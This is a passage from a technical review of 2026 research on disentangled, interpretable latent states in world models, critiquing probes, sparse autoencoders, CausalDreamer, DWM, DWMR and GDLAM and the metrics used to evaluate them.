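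The symbols also depend on the quantizer. The only loss Liu describes for the linear layer is the commitment loss, which pulls vectors towards their codebook entries but does nothing to keep different vectors apart. In two of the three settings Liu tried, the vectors collapsed onto very few entries, and in the third they used five of the eight. An earlier version that averaged the patches at each time step showed no significant difference in grasp angle ($p = 0.36$).

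Liu takes the shared main symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions compactly, with a common core of physical structure. The linear layer could have produced the same pattern by pulling the vectors closer together. Liu lists the quantizer as a possible confound and proposes analysing the continuous latents directly, which would be a better first step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mention a study by Joseph and colleagues, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), that applies layer-by-layer probes and targeted ablations to V-JEPA 2 without a quantizer.

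### Sparse autoencoders on world-model latents

A sparse autoencoder is another way to add a code to an existing model. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction means one thing. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a version for robot models that predict both the world and the robot's actions. From a normalised activation $\tilde x$, it computes

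$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde x,\ k)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Unlike a probe, this needs no labels, so it can turn up factors that the researcher did not think of.

But sparse features need not match the factors. Suppose again that the gridworld agent lacks the key in half of the frames, holds it beside a closed door in a quarter, and still holds it after opening the door in the remaining quarter. If the features are "key held" and "door open", an average of 0.75 are active per frame. If they are "key held, door closed" and "key held, door open", the average falls to 0.5. Pressure towards sparsity therefore favours the second pair, which mixes the two factors.

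In *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand trained DreamerV3 with a sparsity penalty in Crafter, a survival game on a grid. This was more an intervention than a probe of a trained model. Without the penalty, materials such as wood and rock were spread over many entries of the recurrent state. With it, each material seemed to settle in one entry, and reward fell slightly. The evidence is two correlation plots without a disentanglement score, which is too little to support a conclusion.

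*LpWM* (2026) builds sparsity into a JEPA world model from the start. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes an object into place, the model outperformed the dense LeWM by up to 57 per cent in success rate when both had medium-sized predictors. The paper also reports that the set of active latents indicates which regime the environment is in, while their magnitudes carry the continuous state within that regime. Such a representation is easy to interpret but not fully modular. For example, a latent that is zero when a door is closed and otherwise stores the agent's column would carry information about both the door and the column.

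### A rotation that a linear probe cannot detect

An ordinary linear probe's score, like world2vec's recovery scores, stays the same after any invertible linear mixing of the latents. Zhang's ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, but rotating the latents doesn't change the penalty, because the matching weights rotate too and keep their length. A latent state with one factor per latent therefore gets the same score as a rotated copy with all the factors mixed.

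Zheng and colleagues compared randomly rotated latent states with latents that their method had realigned. Checks that used all the latents together did not distinguish the two, but the realigned latents did better on all six tasks that relied on only a few latents. These included editing pictures, planning with a controller fitted to few transitions, and detecting surprising events. In the rotated state, changing one latent changed several physical factors at once.

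The simplest further test is therefore to limit how many latents the probe may use. Suppose the latents are the mixtures $x + 4k$ and $x - 4k$, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of the six columns and, independently, holds the key half the time. A probe with both latents recovers the column perfectly, but with only one its $R^2$ drops to 0.42. If $x$ and $k$ had separate latents, one latent would be enough to recover the column perfectly. Modularity and compactness scores extend this check to every latent and factor.

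Single entries in a transformer's hidden layers may have no special meaning, so it is fairer to ask whether factors occupy separate directions. Even if a probe can read a factor along a direction, changing the state along that direction may also change other factors. Suppose the latents are $z_1 = x + 4k$ and $z_2 = x$, where $x$ is the agent's column and $k$ represents the key. The probe for the column is $z_2$. Raising $z_2$ by 1 while holding $z_1$ fixed moves the agent one column to the right, but it also lowers $k$ by 1/4, because $k = (z_1 - z_2)/4$. Decoding the edited state can reveal this side effect, which a probe can't detect.

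Correlated factors can also make a probe's score misleading. Suppose an agent rarely finds the key, so that it has no key in 90 per cent of frames, holds the key with the door closed in 5 per cent, and holds the key with the door open in 5 per cent. A latent state that records only whether the agent holds the key then gives a linear probe for the door an $R^2$ of 0.47, because the door is open only when the agent holds the key. Testing the probe only on frames in which the agent holds the key would expose this, because the latent state is the same in all of them and the probe can only guess whether the door is open.

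A proper test of IRIS would shift the hidden state along the direction the probe found for the ball, decode the predicted frame and measure the ball, the paddle and the score. If only the ball moved, by an amount that grew with the shift, and random shifts of the same size had no similar effect, that would be evidence of a separate direction for the ball.

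## World models built to separate factors: four designs of 2026

Nothing in the training of IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3 encourages them to keep factors separate. Four designs from 2026 add such an incentive. *CausalDreamer* sorts the latent state into four groups. *DWM*, by Zhang, Du and colleagues, separates the changes an agent causes from those that would happen anyway. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* represents the state as bits and penalises dependence between them. GDLAM, by Yang and colleagues, divides a code for actions into groups. *CausalDreamer* is a workshop submission, and the other three are preprints.

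The best evidence of separation is for coarse groups. None of the four papers shows that a single latent encodes a single factor of the environment's state. Three of them report better planning or control, but other differences between the models could explain much of the gain.

### Sending the action to some groups only

*CausalDreamer* starts from a tokenizer, here an autoencoder that turns each video frame into 4,096 numbers, $V_t$. The tokenizer stays frozen. Four small networks each read all 4,096 numbers and output a group of 1,024. Two of them also receive the agent's last action:

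$$Z_t^k = \begin{cases} f_k(V_t, a_{t-1}) & \text{for the two controllable groups,} \\ f_k(V_t) & \text{for the two uncontrollable groups.} \end{cases}$$

One controllable and one uncontrollable group, $Z^{AR}$ and $Z^{\bar A R}$, feed a reward predictor $h$. With $z_t$ for all four groups together, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(z_t) - V_t\|^2 + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(h(Z_t^{AR}, Z_t^{\bar A R}),\, r_t\big)\big].$$

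The first term measures how well a decoder $Q$ recovers the tokenizer's numbers from the groups. The second is the cross-entropy between the predicted and the actual reward. A dynamics model that has already learned to predict $V_t$ is then fine-tuned to predict $z_t$ instead.

Routing the action to a group does not show that the group holds only controllable content. Frame $V_t$ already shows the effect of the action $a_{t-1}$, so if the gridworld agent has just picked up the key, an "uncontrollable" group can copy that fact from the frame. A controllable group can also store the lamp.

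The losses allow a solution that doesn't sort content by controllability. If every network ignores the action and copies a different quarter of $V_t$, the reconstruction loss is zero. This solution is also easy to reach, because $Q$ starts as the identity function. The reward term might make the action useful to one group, since some rewards depend on the action, but it doesn't keep controllable content in one place.

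CausalDreamer's dynamics model lets every group respond to the action, as the paper acknowledges. Letting only the controllable groups respond, as IFactor does, could have reinforced the routing, because an uncontrollable group that stored the key would then be hard to predict. The paper suggests this restriction as a next step and says that it did not test whether the controllable groups capture the action's effects.

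### Changing only the background

The split by relevance to reward has better support. *CausalDreamer* tests it on two simulated tasks, catching a ball in a cup and turning a spinner with a finger. The researchers run each episode twice with the same simulator states, actions and rewards, once with the normal background and once with different colours. They then encode both versions and measure where the latent state changes.

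In the cup task, 79 per cent of the change fell in the two groups that the reward predictor has no access to, and in the spinner task 74 per cent did. The corresponding half of the tokenizer's original numbers accounted for 44 and 46 per cent, close to an even split. The re-encoding therefore moved much of the background out of the reward-relevant groups, though 21 per cent of the change remained there in the cup task and 26 per cent in the spinner task.

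This test checks whether background information leaks into the reward-relevant groups, but not whether reward information leaks into the reward-irrelevant ones. If all four groups stored the ball's position and only the reward-irrelevant ones stored the background, the test would give a perfect result even though the reward-irrelevant groups contained information about the reward. The training loss does not penalise this. Moving the ball against a fixed background would test for it.

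A similar pair of tests could check controllability. A researcher could keep the frame fixed and change only the action given to the networks, which would show whether the controllable groups use the action at all. The researcher could also start two episodes from the same state, take a different action in each, and encode the frames that follow. This would show whether the effects of the action stay out of the uncontrollable groups.

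### Changing only the action

Zhang and colleagues separate causes of change instead of parts of the state. A block on a tilted table slides downhill even if the agent does nothing. They call this the world effect and define it as the expected change in the latent state under a zero action $\mathbf 0$:

$$\Delta z_t^{\text{world}} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\ a_t = \mathbf 0\big] - z_t.$$

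Any other change counts as the action effect. This definition doesn't require the two effects to be additive in the physical world, because the action effect includes any interaction between them.

Their method, DWM, adds a second output to an existing world model such as LeWM. The usual output $\hat z$ predicts the whole next latent state. The new one, the world head, outputs a vector $\hat z^w$, and the difference $\hat z^a = \hat z - \hat z^w$ represents the action's part. Two extra losses shape the split:

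- A contrastive loss pairs each history with two different actions, by shuffling the actions within a batch. The world head should point in the same direction for both actions, but in different directions for different histories.
- An orthogonality loss, $|\cos(\hat z^w, \hat z^a)|$, pushes the two parts to be perpendicular.

To check the result, Zhang and colleagues held the history fixed, tried several random actions and measured how much each output varied. The world head's variance was 0.2 per cent of the full prediction's on a block-pushing task, 0.5 per cent on a navigation task and 1.1 per cent on a two-jointed arm. The world head therefore hardly responds to the action, as the contrastive loss trained it to do.

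A world head can ignore the action without predicting what the world does by itself. Suppose two latents hold the position of an object that never moves, (1, 2), and a third holds how far the block has slid. The next latent state would be (1, 2, 3) with no push, and is (1, 2, 4) with a push along the slope. The correct world part is (1, 2, 3), which leaves (0, 0, 1) for the action. The cosine between these is 0.80, so the orthogonality loss penalises the correct split. If the world head instead output (1, 2, 0), the action part would be (0, 0, 4) and the cosine would be zero. That output would ignore the action and still distinguish this history from others, but it would contain no information about gravity.

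The encoder trains at the same time and could learn latents that avoid this conflict, so the example shows only what the losses permit. A direct test would run the simulator with a zero action and compare the encoded result with the world head's output. The definition of the world effect suggests this comparison, but Zhang and colleagues report only how sensitive the outputs are to the action.

They also changed the direction of gravity after training. The action's part stayed almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9991 between the old and new settings. This is consistent with a clean separation, but a vector that barely varied under any condition would also give a value near 1, and they report no cosine similarity between different actions for comparison.

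### Planning when the world moves by itself

Zhang and colleagues discard the world head after training, so the planner never uses the split directly. Any benefit must come from how the extra losses changed the encoder and predictor. The table shows the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded, first on the standard tasks and then on versions with added motion.

| Task | Added motion | LeWM, standard task | LeWM, added motion | DWM, added motion |
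|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | The block slides downhill | 94.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | Gravity pulls the arm down | 82.0 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | The agent drifts steadily | 94.0 | 60.0 | 76.7 |

DWM improved LeWM's success rate by 13 percentage points on average. Two other methods of structuring the latent state, added to LeWM in the same way, improved it by at most 6 points on any task. DWM also improved the success rate of a second world model, DINO-WM, by about 10 points on average, so the gain is probably not due to a peculiarity of LeWM.

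LeWM's large drop is weaker evidence that mixed causes are the problem. Hitting a target is harder when the block keeps sliding, so even a planner with a perfect model might succeed less often. Planning with the true simulator would show how much of the drop comes from the task itself, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this. They did rule out the explanation that LeWM had seen too few zero-action frames in training. Mixing 30 per cent of such frames into its PushT training data left its success rate about the same, at 30 per cent.

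The contribution of each loss is also uncertain. On PushT, success rose from 40 to 42 to 44 per cent as the orthogonality loss was strengthened, but with 50 attempts per setting, each increase is one extra success. The main results are averaged over three runs of the planner, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary if the world model were retrained from a different random start.

Prediction improved more clearly than planning. On the arm, the error in predicted joint angles 20 steps ahead fell by 26 per cent. In another task, catching a ball on a string in a cup, the latent prediction error fell from 0.671 to 0.089, but planning success rose only from 36.8 to 42.8 per cent. Each model's latent error is measured in its own latent space, so part of this drop in latent error may come from latents that are easier to predict.

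### Planning with four groups

*CausalDreamer* reports planning scores on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. The planner tries action sequences in the world model and picks those with the highest predicted reward. Each altered task is a training task with a changed background, object or maze layout.

| Tasks | Model before re-encoding | Matched control | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
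| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions | 0.246 | not reported | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | not reported | −0.055 |

The matched control trained the same dynamics model on the same data for the same number of extra steps, but with the tokenizer's original numbers. Its score suggests that extra training alone didn't produce the gain. However, the control's average covers 10 random seeds per task, while the others cover 20. The altered tasks, where the gain was largest, had no control.

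The control also leaves another explanation open, because CausalDreamer's re-encoding learned from rewards and the tokenizer did not. A single ungrouped re-encoding trained with the same reward loss would show whether the four groups matter or whether reward information is enough.

Most of the gain in the first row comes from one task, turning the spinner, where the score rose from 0.067 to 0.237. Without that task, the average would rise only from 0.187 to 0.195. The results on the altered tasks are more informative. CausalDreamer did better on all three tasks with a new background or object and worse on all three with a new maze layout, as one would expect if the re-encoding mainly filtered out irrelevant appearance. But each result is an average over 20 seeds with one episode per seed, and the paper reports no significance tests.

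In *Disentangled World Models*, a peer-reviewed paper from the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, Wang, Zhang and colleagues test a separation penalty more directly. They first train a related model on videos with distracting colours, then train a world model based on DreamerV2, using the β-VAE's penalty in both stages. When they removed the penalty from both, the agent learned a simulated running task more slowly. Too strong a penalty also hurt the agent, because it made image reconstruction worse. Their evidence that the penalty separated factors consists of selected images in which varying one latent changes, for example, the colour of the robot arm.

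In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) divide the state by object, then divide each object's state into fixed and changing properties. They report that their model learns faster and generalises better than other world models on simulated robot tasks. Their agent also chooses which objects to bring into contact and learns separate skills for doing so, so the results don't show that the separated state alone caused the improvement.

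### Bits that vary independently

*Discrete World Models via Regularization* (DWMR) is designed for a finer separation. Its encoder outputs a probability $p_k$ for each of $K$ bits and rounds it to 0 or 1. A predictor takes the bits and the action and outputs the next bits. DWMR uses no decoder, rewards or contrastive pairs. It adds four penalties to the prediction loss to keep the bits informative.

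The variance penalty stops a bit from staying constant. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of $p_k$ over a batch of images, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{var}} = \frac1K \sum_k \max(0,\ \gamma - \sigma_k),$$

where $\gamma$ lies just below 0.5, the standard deviation of a fair bit.

The correlation penalty discourages pairs of bits from repeating each other. With $\tilde p_k$ for the probability after rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it averages over all pairs of different bits:

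$$\mathcal L_{\text{cor}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\ \big|\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_i\, \tilde p_j]\big|.$$

Pairs can look unrelated while three bits together are redundant. Take the door $d$, the key $k$ and a third bit that stores $d$ XOR $k$, with all four combinations of door and key equally common. No two of these bits are correlated, but any two determine the third. The coskewness penalty catches this:

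$$\mathcal L_{\text{cos}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,j,\,k \text{ distinct}}\ \big|\mathbb{E}[\tilde p_i\, \tilde p_j\, \tilde p_k]\big|.$$

After rescaling, each bit is −1 or 1. The product of the three bits is −1 in every state, so its average is also −1, whereas three independent bits would give an average of 0.

The last penalty concerns the dynamics. It estimates the fraction $\delta$ of bits that one action flips and penalises values outside a permitted window with centre $m$ and half-width $w$:

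$$\mathcal L_{\text{loc}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ |\delta - m| - w)^2\big].$$

For example, the window might allow between one and six flips. This locality penalty is based on the idea that an action changes only a few facts about the world.

The first three penalties can't separate the door from the key. A code with only the two bits $d$ XOR $k$ and $k$ has maximal variance, no correlation and no third bit, so it scores as well as a code with $d$ and $k$. The locality penalty could use the agent's actions to distinguish the two codes, but picking up the key flips two bits of the mixed code, and the penalty allows one to six bits to change.

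### Whether the bits match facts about the puzzle

The main benchmark is the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles and a gap fill a three-by-three board and each move slides a tile into the gap. The images show handwritten digits, with new handwriting in every frame. DWMR uses 64 bits.

A natural code for this puzzle would have bits such as "tile 3 is in the top left cell", but DWMR's penalties discourage such bits. When all arrangements are equally common, each bit is true one time in nine, so its standard deviation is 0.31, well below the target. The bits are also correlated, because tile 3 can't be in two cells at once.

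Sixty-four bits about the board also cannot all be independent, because about 17.5 bits are enough to number the puzzle's 181,440 reachable arrangements. Bits that recorded the handwriting could add more variety, but they would be impossible to predict. If the correlation and coskewness penalties were both zero, the remaining dependence would have to involve four or more bits at a time. For example, one bit could store the XOR of three others, and no pair or triple of those four bits would reveal the redundancy. The penalties can therefore favour bits that mix several facts.

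The reported results don't show whether this happened. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* trains a linear probe on all 64 bits together to identify the tile in each cell. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

| Version | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| All penalties | 93 | 95 |
| No variance penalty | 12 | 11 |
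| No correlation penalty | 42 | 39 |
| No coskewness penalty | 56 | 67 |
| No locality penalty | 89 | 38 |

Without the variance penalty, the code collapsed. The correlation and coskewness penalties were also very important, apparently because they stop the encoder from using many bits for the same information. Removing the locality penalty harmed only one of ten runs on clean images but did much more damage on noisy ones. After one predicted step, the full model was 86 per cent accurate on clean images and 83 per cent accurate on noisy ones.

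These scores measure explicitness. They are evidence against the most extreme mixing, because a linear probe would fail if most bits stored XORs of many facts. But a code in which every bit depends on several cells could still score highly. The paper reports no test of single bits and leaves the interpretability of the learned transitions to future work. Measuring the information each bit shares with each cell would be straightforward. A variant of DWMR with an added decoder would also allow latent interventions on single bits.

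On clean images from a second benchmark, a game about sliding across an icy grid, DWMR's average probe score was 99 out of 100, compared with 92 to 96 for three models that rely on reconstructing images. Both benchmarks are deterministic and show the whole state in every frame. The experiments include no planning, so they can't show whether these bits help an agent.

### Groups of latent actions

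GDLAM separates changes, while the other designs' latents describe states. It is a latent action model, which compresses the difference between two consecutive frames into a code, the latent action. A predictor must then reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and this code. Such models can learn from videos without recorded actions, and a world model can later use the code in place of real actions.

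Yang and colleagues divide the code into four groups of 32 numbers. Each group has its own noisy bottleneck, like a small VAE, and its own gate, a mask that determines which parts of the image the group can influence. Two penalties keep the groups' numbers small and their gates compact. Another designates one group for slowly changing appearance and pushes it to be perpendicular to the rest. The most important one, according to the ablations, penalises the squared cosine between every pair of groups:

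$$\mathcal L_{\text{mx}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos^2\!\big(a^{(i)}, a^{(j)}\big).$$

Perpendicular vectors can still carry the same information. If $s$ measures how far a robot's hand moved, the groups $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$ have a cosine of zero, yet both encode $s$. The penalty alone therefore can't guarantee that the groups encode different factors, which makes the measurements important.

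The scores use 5,000 held-out robot transitions. Yang and colleagues call the scores "label-free" because training uses no labels, but the scoring does use labels. The factors are the seven numbers in the robot's recorded action, six for the movement of its hand and one for its gripper.

| Model | Modularity | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| MVP-LAM, the best of five earlier models | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

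### How the metrics change when latents come in groups

For modularity, Yang and colleagues pool the information within each group and apply Ridgeway and Mozer's formula to the groups. They count each earlier model as a single group, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A single group that carries all seven factors equally well scores 0, even if each number in it encodes only one factor.

Four groups can't give each of seven factors a group of its own either. If three groups carry two factors each and one carries the last, all equally strongly, the score is

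$$\tfrac14\Big[3\big(1 - \tfrac16\big) + 1\Big] = 0.875.$$

GDLAM's score of 0.86 would be close to this limit. The formula hardly penalises a group for carrying two factors, so groups that each mix two directions of movement could still score highly.

The description of the other two metrics is ambiguous. The main text of the paper says that all three treat the groups as units, but the formulas for MIG and DCI use individual numbers. The published DCI values settle the question for that metric. A model with only one unit would have a DCI of exactly 0, because the unit is equally important for every factor, yet the earlier models score 0.49 to 0.60. With four units and seven factors, DCI could not exceed

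$$\frac{\log 4}{\log 7} \approx 0.71,$$

so GDLAM's 0.88 must also come from individual numbers. It suggests that single numbers in the code tend to specialise in one part of the robot's action. That is a finer kind of separation than the paper claims for its groups, but it doesn't test the groups.

The MIG of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' estimate that the whole code shares only 1.24 bits with the whole action. If the entropies come from the same 20 equally filled bins that the paper uses for mutual information, each hand movement has an entropy of about 4.3 bits, and at least one number in the code would have to share 2.7 bits with a single movement. The 1.24-bit estimate is a lower bound, and the paper uses such estimates only to rank models, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. The gap is still a reason to treat both as rough.

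The ablations have a similar problem. Without the penalty that separates slow appearance from change, DCI is 0.64 in one table and 0.83 in another, although the full model has 0.88 in both. The effect of dividing the code into groups looks more robust, since GDLAM with one group has a DCI of 0.48.

### Interventions on groups and the results on robots

Yang and colleagues also ran an intervention test, in which they added noise to one group, decoded the result and measured how much the picture changed inside each group's gate. For GDLAM, the average response was 0.91 inside the changed group's own gate and 0.05 inside the other groups' gates. For MVP-LAM, whose code they split in half for the comparison, the figures were 0.68 and 0.24. Replacing a group with the same group from another video gave nearly the same results for GDLAM, so its results don't depend on the artificial noise.

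The test shows that the groups affect different parts of the image. Some of this separation follows from the design, because each group acts on the image through its own gate and training pushes the gates to be compact. A group that controlled both the gripper's position and whether it was open would also pass, since both changes happen in the same region. A second measurement, more informative about the groups' content, used a small network to predict each group from the other three. The average $R^2$ was only 0.14, so the groups share little information.

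GDLAM's codes also improved other models. Replacing the latent actions in DreamDojo, an existing world model, with GDLAM's codes improved image accuracy by 0.39 decibels on average. Robot policies first trained to predict GDLAM's codes succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 57.3 per cent for policies trained to predict MVP-LAM's codes. On a real two-armed robot, with a separate policy for each task, the success rate was 53.1 per cent (85 of 160 attempts) with GDLAM's codes and 48.8 per cent (78 of 160) with DreamDojo's.

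Separation may not have caused these gains. The world model receives the four groups joined into one vector, so its design does not use the division. GDLAM's code also carries more information about the robot's action than the earlier models' codes, according to all three of the paper's estimators. In the ablation, going from one group to four raised DCI and also raised estimated information from 0.94 to 1.24 bits. Training a policy on an ungrouped code with as much information about the action would show how much the groups themselves contribute.
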